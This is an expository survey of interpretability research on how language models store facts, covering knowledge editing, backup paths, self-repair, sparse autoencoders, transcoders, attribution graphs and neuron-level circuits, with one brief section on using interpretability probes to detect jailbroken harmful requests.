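On average across many facts, ROME worked best in the region that causal tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm the location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and tested whether editing a given layer worked better for the facts that tracing had located there.

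Tracing did not predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts also appeared to be stored outside layers 4–9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, yet the edits still worked. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

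Part of the reason is that ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including strengthening a fact and erasing it, the goal for which one would expect its location to matter most. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

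Hase and colleagues explain the mismatch between tracing and editing by noting that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds where a model carries information about a fact, while editing finds where an intervention can change the answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, although many studies had used edits as such evidence. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the mismatch may look different in larger models.

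### Edits that fail to spread

Someone who came to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris would also conclude that it is in France. Models edited to state a new fact often don't produce the statements that follow from it. The editing method ROME needs separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* found that its edits didn't carry over reliably to symmetric relations or synonyms.

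The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether a model gets the consequences of an edit right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used it on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. One model got a third of the logical implications right, based on nine successful edits, and another got half, based on eight. These samples are too small to show much more than that the problem persists.

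Ordinary training can fail in the same way. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts, almost all of which were new to the models. For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It was then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos. The models recalled 97% or more of the single facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of the questions that required combining them.

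The researchers then copied the vector for the starting item, here "embryo", from one layer to another while the model processed the chained question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 18–54%, or 2.2 to 6.2 times the original figure. Copying worked best from early or late layers into middle ones. It added nothing from outside the models, so they must already have contained information that they weren't using. Dai, Rao and colleagues think that fine-tuning puts a fact where the model can use it to answer direct questions, but not always where the model can use it for multi-step reasoning. Once the model answers the direct question correctly, the training error is almost zero, so further training does little to make the fact available elsewhere.

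Trying many pairs of layers and keeping the best one inflates the measured accuracy. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, even copying a vector from an unrelated fact raised accuracy from 11% to 18%, though the right vector raised it to 54%. Dai, Rao and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment. They added a term to the training objective that pulled the middle-layer vector towards the late-layer one, then tested the trained models without any copying. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models.

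### Six ways of asking for one fact

A model may not even use the same parameters for a single fact when the form of the question changes. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked for facts such as the capital of France in six formats:

- continue the sentence "The capital city of France is";
- fill in a blank;
- answer an open question;
- pick the capital from four cities;
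- pick the city that is *not* the capital from two;
- judge whether a statement about the capital is true.

A database would look up the same record each time. If a language model did too, then as soon as it could give a fact in one format, it should be able to give it in every other format it had already mastered. Write $E(f,t)$ for the point in training at which fact $f$ first succeeds in format $t$, and $E(t)$ for the point at which the model masters the format. A shared record predicts:

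$$E(f,t) \le \max\Big(\min_{t' \ne t} E(f,t'),\ E(t)\Big)$$

Elhelo and colleagues tested this "co-emergence" on 105 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during training and released by its developers, using 230 facts and ten wordings per format. They counted a fact as successful in a format if the right answer's average probability, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6, and a format as mastered if at least a quarter of the facts succeeded in it. The prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it, and in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model. With other thresholds, the failure rate was 49–51% for the smaller model and 34–45% for the larger one.

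These failures don't prove that the formats use separate records, because some formats are easier than others. A faint trace of a fact might be enough to pick Paris from a list but not to produce it. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts that a model could at first only recognise, by picking from options or judging a statement, carried over to formats other than true-or-false in 3–42% of cases, compared with 40–90% for facts it could produce.

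If difficulty alone explained the results, however, the same facts would be easy or hard in every format. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by modelling the log-probability of the right answer as one number for the fact plus one for the format. They rejected this additive model at every stage of the language model's training, and in the final version particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation. Some of that may be a ceiling effect, because a log-probability can't go above zero, which leaves little room for facts to differ in easy formats.

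Their more direct evidence comes from the parameters. For each fact in each format, they trained a mask, which is a list of neurons and attention heads to intervene on. (For this part they used four other models, dropped the sentence-continuation format and added some two-step questions.) The training objective had four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{necessary}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sufficient}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{specific}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

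A mask is necessary if switching off its parts reduces the model to guessing. To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced "France" with a meaningless placeholder and copied in the activations of those parts from a normal run. If the mask is sufficient, this should restore the answer. A mask is specific if neither intervention has the same effect on other facts in the same format or on the same fact in other formats. The last term keeps the number of parts in the mask small.

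In tests on countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, using wordings the masks had not been trained on, switching off a mask reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29–89%, depending on the format, and changed no other accuracy by more than 8%. In the same tests, copying in the activations restored 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model the drops ranged from 10% to 93%, so some of its masks did very little. The main experiment did not allow masks for the same fact to share parts, but when Elhelo and colleagues allowed sharing, the neurons in two such masks overlapped by only about 5% on average.

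These results don't fit a single record of each fact with a separate output route for each format. Damage to the record would affect the fact in every format, and damage to a route would affect every fact in that format. But the search rewarded masks for being separable, so it could have missed parts that several formats share. Elhelo and colleagues warn that a mask can restore an answer without containing the whole fact, because other parameters may contribute in ways the masks don't capture. They also included only facts that a model could already handle well in every format.

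The masks may help explain why writing out reasoning improves recall. Switching off a format's own mask reduced a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on landmark questions by 20–72% when it answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging mask from another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% with reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning seems able to draw on parameters it would otherwise use for other kinds of question.

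### More than one path to "German"

Hochman and colleagues, whose work complicated the standard account of enrichment, kept the question fixed and used two operations to look for the layers needed to answer it. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

The *lock* operation copies the vector at Merkel's name after a chosen layer into the same position in all later layers, so those layers can't change it. In the example, layer 9 was the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" after locking.

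The *isolate* operation tests which of the layers up to that point matter. Only a few chosen layers process Merkel's vector, each starting from the output of the previous chosen layer. The layers in between receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The search skips as many layers as it can at each step. A jump to layer 5 produced "English", so at least one of the skipped layers was needed. A jump to layer 4 preserved "German", and from there the search could jump to layer 8.

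To look for backup paths, the researchers let the search run past the layer where the answer was normally ready. It found a different working path for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. In Llama, these backup paths ended at about layer 14 on average, compared with layer 5 for the main paths. For about a third of facts, the first part of the main path could be joined to the last part of the backup.

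It is less clear whether models use the backups in normal operation. Hochman and colleagues say the backups could be remnants of training that models use only when researchers intervene. The backups' position also depends on the method. When the researchers gave the skipped layers a copy of Merkel's vector instead of activations for Bill Gates, the average end point in Llama moved from layer 14 to layer 18.

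The paths may explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If a name's vector has to go through several transformations, an edit to any of them can succeed, regardless of where the fact came from.

### When a model seems to repair itself

The backup heads that take over in GPT-2 small are one case of what researchers call self-repair. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because other components make up the remaining 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported self-repair in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to contribute more. The finding was puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so keeping spare capacity for that seems to waste parameters.

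*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no backup switches on when part of a model is removed. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to a score, and a later neuron that responds to it subtracts 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The later neuron has only stopped subtracting, although the smaller drop looks like repair.

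They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the core's signal to different doses $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed:

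$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat and then jump, while that of a counterweight should follow a straight line with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at other doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91.

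Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output favours or suppresses words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. Judging whether a statement is true also differs from recalling a fact. But if recall works similarly, a model could give the same answer after ablation without having a second copy of the fact.

### Distributed, redundant or unexplainable

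"Distributed", "redundant" and "unexplainable" are different claims about a fact, though they are easy to confuse. A fact is *distributed* if the model needs several parts working together to produce it. It is *redundant* if more than one set of parts could produce it without the others. It is *unexplainable* if no account that people can use would show how the model gets from the question to the answer.

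The mixed two-neuron layer needs both neurons to produce its original output for Beats Music. The fact is therefore distributed but not redundant, and a short table explains it completely.

The evidence that real models distribute facts is strong. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to it. The researchers searched for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each of 200 well-known people and places. In Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of these neurons were in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of normal but hardly changed its recall about Donald Trump. The researchers found this kind of selective loss for 131 of the 200 people and places.

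The researchers also reversed the test. They replaced a name with "X", gave the "X" the average vector for a person or place, and activated one neuron. For questions the model could normally answer, the right answer was then among its top five in 63% of cases, compared with 2% when they activated the wrong neuron.

These neurons look more like access points, as Yona and colleagues describe them, than stores. The Obama neuron responds to most misspellings and variants of his name and affects recall of many facts about him, so it seems to identify him while later layers supply the details. Multiplying by −3 also adds the opposite signal as well as removing the original. The results were weaker in the other six models. A narrow access point in some models is compatible with Hochman and colleagues' finding that several layers have to process a name before the model can answer.

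The case for redundancy is good but more limited. Backup paths show that a model can retrieve most of the tested facts another way when an intervention forces it to, but not that it keeps spare copies for normal use. The format-specific masks don't show redundancy either, because losing one often does a lot of harm to direct answers, which interchangeable copies would largely prevent. But the masks do mean that an attempt to remove a fact could leave it retrievable through a different kind of question.

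This evidence doesn't show that stored facts are unexplainable. Information spread over many neurons can still be readable. For example, a linear map can recover "trumpet" from the vector for Miles Davis. But distribution and redundancy make an explanation longer, because it has to cover several layers, alternative paths and different forms of question. Elhelo and colleagues used about 2,200 hours of GPU time on masks for 437 facts, or roughly five hours each. At that rate, a million facts would take five million hours, and the result would be a list of the parts that matter for each answer, not a description of the algorithm they carry out.

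## Can learned features describe everything a model represents?

If single neurons are poor units for explaining how a model stores facts, researchers can look for better ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers usually explain such mixtures by superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, although some now think this explanation is wrong. If it is right, the features should still exist as directions that span many neurons.

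### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a tiny network that squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents it. The bias $b$ shifts the recovered values, ReLU sets negative ones to zero, and $I_i$ is the feature's importance in the training loss $L$.

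With five features and two numbers in $h$, how the network stored the features depended on how often each one occurred. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important features a direction each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

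To see why a pentagon can work, suppose that the five directions are 72 degrees apart, each about 1.2 long, and that the bias is −0.45. If feature 1 is present alone at full strength, its own value comes out as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The two neighbouring features get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the two on the far side get negative numbers, which ReLU removes. Trouble starts when two features are present together:

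| Features present | Recovered 1 | Recovered 2 | Recovered 3 | Recovered 4 | Recovered 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both present, the network recovers neither and weakly detects feature 2, which is absent. But if each of the five features is independently present on 10% of inputs, two or more appear together on only about 8%. A network that kept two features and dropped three would miss at least one feature on 27% of inputs, so overlap is worthwhile when features are rare.

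Each of the two numbers in $h$ mixes several features, but reading $h$ along the five directions usually recovers the input. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that real networks do something similar on a much larger scale, though they say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training language models without superposition, but gave up. In a simple example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features each call for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts the right word when A is present and splits its probability evenly among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.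 Training on next-word prediction therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition.

### Training a dictionary

Bricken and colleagues instead left the model alone and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder or SAE, to find the directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

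$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \lambda \underbrace{\sum_i f_i(x)}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active. The matrix $W_e$ and bias $b_e$ calculate those activations, $b_d$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The number $\lambda$ sets how much extra error the SAE will accept in return for less feature activity. The penalty is essential, because a dictionary with more entries than $x$ has numbers can rebuild the same vector in endless ways. Requiring most entries to be zero narrows the choice. (Later designs penalise the number of active features directly, or, in the case of TopK SAEs, fix it.)

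The 2023 study used a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They examined the 4,096-feature dictionary most closely and argued that its typical feature was interpretable. Within a year, others had trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

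An SAE describes a vector but not the computation that produced it. A typical SAE feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing how one feature affects another through an MLP layer quickly becomes unmanageable. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a wider layer with only a few units active at once. Transcoders bear more directly on how a model stores knowledge because they imitate what the layer's parameters do.

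Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea across layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

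The vector $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero.

With a trained transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues can draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt:

1. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
2. Wherever the imitation falls short, add an "error node" that supplies the difference, so that the totals match the original model exactly.
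3. Freeze the attention heads' weights at their values from the original run.
4. Calculate how much each active feature $s$ adds to each later feature $t$. This is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ times the strength of its connection to $t$.
5. Prune the features and connections that matter least to the answer, then group similar features by hand.

Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

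### From Dallas to Austin

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised that answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

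In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" features and this group both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by pushing the activations of groups of features below zero. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but hardly affected the capital-promoting group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-promoting group made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

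The Sacramento result is good evidence for an intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce it. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. The full graph is also more complicated than this account suggests. One "Texas" feature responds mainly to Texan law and government, and a late feature suppresses "Austin" just when it is the likely next word, somewhat like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found.

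The graph breaks a two-part question into two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and shows the model using both. These facts appear as connections between features. Lindsey and colleagues note that other work has examined single steps of recall in more depth than their graphs do.

### How a model comes to say it can't answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is obscure, and the model replied that it could find no record of him. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

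The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features switches on in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names, which are active for names in general, reinforce this group. When the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model answers.

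When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty instead of answering.

The mechanism depends on whether a name is familiar, so the model may answer even when it doesn't have the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some "known entity" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. Recognising the name was apparently enough for the model to answer with a plausible guess.

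Activating the "unfamiliar name" features should have made the model decline the Jordan question, but it didn't. Most of the effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in these successful cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

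How much the features miss depends on the measure. On the Claude model, the transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7%, with about 235 features active per token. On a simpler 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues reduced the error to 11.5%. But when they ran that model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers and no error nodes to correct it, small errors at each layer built up, and its top next-token prediction matched the original model's only half the time. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones.

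Error nodes make the graph's totals match again, but they have no inputs and no interpretation. In one example, a user asks, in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software, and Claude refuses. Almost every node over the scrambled text is an error node, so the graph can't show what in the request caused the refusal.

A separate gap is that the method freezes the attention weights, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the graph attributed the answer "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally" without showing that attention had picked out that word because "Aunt" came before it. When they asked in which year the Second World War ended, with three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to 1945 but left out how the model identified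 1945 as correct, which is the step that matters for studying stored facts.

A graph can also be wrong where it looks complete. Given an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a loop that the original model may contain, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reproduced the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement. The evidence that this happens in real language models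 is still preliminary.

### The part that persists as dictionaries grow

Researchers measure an SAE's remainder either by the share of variation in the activations that it fails to reproduce, or by the harm done when its reconstructions replace the originals inside the model:

$$\Delta L = L(\text{model run with } \hat{x}) - L(\text{model run with } x)$$

Here $L$ is the model's next-token prediction loss. The two measures can give different results. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smallest, allowing more features to be active made little difference to the variation explained but generally reduced the harm to predictions. Reconstructions from the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance, those from the next three did markedly worse, and those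 from later layers gradually improved. Models seem to do much of the work of looking up a subject in early layers, so the poor reconstructions there may make facts harder to study.

Would a bigger dictionary fix this? Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error in two to find out:

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

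The matrix $B$ is the linear map that best predicts the SAE's error from the original activation $x$, and $e(x)$ is the remaining error. If an SAE only lacks some features, and those features are directions in $x$, much of its error should be linear in $x$. On Google's Gemma 2 models, a linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE.

The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant while dictionary size increased by several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part separately. Those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well, and their features were less interpretable. The nonlinear part also hurt the model's predictions in proportion to its size. The pattern suggests that scaling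 up alone won't remove it, though this is an extrapolation to larger dictionaries.

Rare knowledge is a different obstacle because its features may exist but be too numerous to find. Chris Olah (2024), in an earlier issue of *Circuits Updates*, noted that a dictionary of 13 million features for Claude had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops there and which streets cross. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the dictionary would need to be at least a hundred times larger, with more than a billion features. Olah suggests that the vast majority of a model's features may be this rare, and that the rarest may be effectively impossible to extract without a breakthrough. The argument assumes that each piece of knowledge has its own feature, but a model could instead combine more general features. If Olah is right,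 dictionaries will miss obscure facts first, and those facts make up much of what a full account of stored knowledge would have to cover.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four designs were given the right dictionary size and sparsity, and all explained about 71% of the variation. However, three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

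### Are these the right features?

Even the features a dictionary contains may not be the model's own units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew, which is called feature splitting. Splitting can leave gaps in general features. For example, a feature for US cities may not be active for New York and Los Angeles because more specific features cover them. A larger dictionary may therefore reduce reconstruction error while its features move further from the concepts a researcher wants to study.

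Dictionaries also depend on chance. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training the same SAE twice on the same model and data might yield different concepts. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, which they took as some evidence that features are more than a convenient description. Both can be true if the common features recur and the rest don't, but then a dictionary can't be a definitive list of a model's features.

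Some concepts may not be single directions. Researchers have found that certain models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, as circles. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it may have one continuous feature for time instead of seven separate ones. Olah considers this manageable because points on the circle still combine by addition, and scaling one up still makes it stronger. Most existing methods need only those two properties. Engels and colleagues mention a more troublesome case, in which small recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks stored information in layers like an onion's, which no set of directions can separate. It is unknown whether large language models do anything similar.

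### SAEs against simple probes

If dictionaries capture the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised with a "jailbreak", wording designed to get round a model's refusals. The team trained the detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

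A linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect at detecting harmful prompts, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap with the linear probe. SAE features did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, though the team thought they could have found these another way.

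*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported similar results across many datasets. SAE-based probes sometimes outperformed standard methods, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve performance. After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team moved most of its effort away from basic research on SAEs.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test doesn't measure what the team wanted to know. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors, because a detector limited to a few clean concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that draws on everything. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on several failures, and that a gap this large still suggested the SAEs had missed the right concept.

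Marks has a point about the detectors that used only a few features, but it doesn't apply to another of the team's results. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. That probe still did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations. The reconstruction had evidently lost some of the relevant information.

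### Can better dictionaries shrink the remainder?

Defenders of the approach reply that current dictionaries are early attempts. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger cross-layer transcoders had lower error and more interpretable features, though the graphs improved less with each increase in size. Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error by predicting part of it from the features of earlier layers. Smith and colleagues, though pessimistic, highlighted Matryoshka SAEs, which made substantial progress on holes in general features with a fairly small change to the training objective. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that a future form of SAE may be useful where current ones are not.

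Work in 2026 has targeted specific faults. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* seeks dictionaries that come out nearly the same in every training run. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* addresses the kind of loss that DeepMind found. A reconstruction can be close to the original by squared error and still lack a small component that a probe needs, so the paper tests whether information that a linear probe could read from the original remains readable from the reconstruction. The design of the autoencoder can also matter a great deal. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, when all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a closely related design recovered only three features.

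Other results from the same year are less encouraging. In He and colleagues' sparse autoencoders for attention outputs, a dictionary of about 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less reliably than one of about 16,000 with the same number of active features, possibly because of feature splitting.

It is also hard to tell when a dictionary has improved. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while keeping parts of the SAEs random. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and finding concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and did no worse at targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). A new design could therefore score slightly higher on all of these tests without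 better capturing the features the model uses.

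## Are a model's own neurons readable?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave part of a model's activations unexplained, but neurons leave no remainder because the model computes with them directly. Researchers had mostly abandoned neurons as units of explanation because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups went back to them, and some now think people can read most of the neurons in a large language model without first decomposing its activations.

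### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for one simple behaviour. All four work at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. Given "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer the singular verb "does" to the plural "do", even though "managers" is closer. Let $m$ be the lead of the right verb's score over the wrong one's. To test a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and calculated how much of the lead survived:

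$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A perfectly faithful circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others unchanged. If the lead comes entirely from the circuit, it should then disappear.

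In a model with about 459,000 neurons at each word position, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features needed about as many units.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs over neurons, which Arora and colleagues attribute partly to researchers using the output of an MLP layer, after the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the neurons' contributions. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. This is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes a neuron's activation a natural unit of the computation, unlike any single number in the mixed output.

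The other choice was how to rank the neurons. The usual method adds up derivatives along a path, much like the score that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, and it is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values for one prompt. What remains is linear, so a single pass is enough to score neuron $v$:

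$$\text{Attr}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial\, m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

The term $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the original sentence and a matching one that begins "The athletes". The frozen model is used only to choose the neurons, and all the faithfulness tests ran on the original model.

They also tested the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with a transcoder. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. They did this without training a second network or needing error nodes.

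Choosing between "does" and "do" is a very simple language task, though. Arora and colleagues point out that real text is messier than their templates, and that for many interesting behaviours researchers may have no hypothesis from which to build matching sentences. Their result held when they ranked neurons without matching sentences, but the task was still verb agreement. A list of 200 neurons also shows only which neurons are involved, not what each one contributes.

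### The claim that networks are "already clean"

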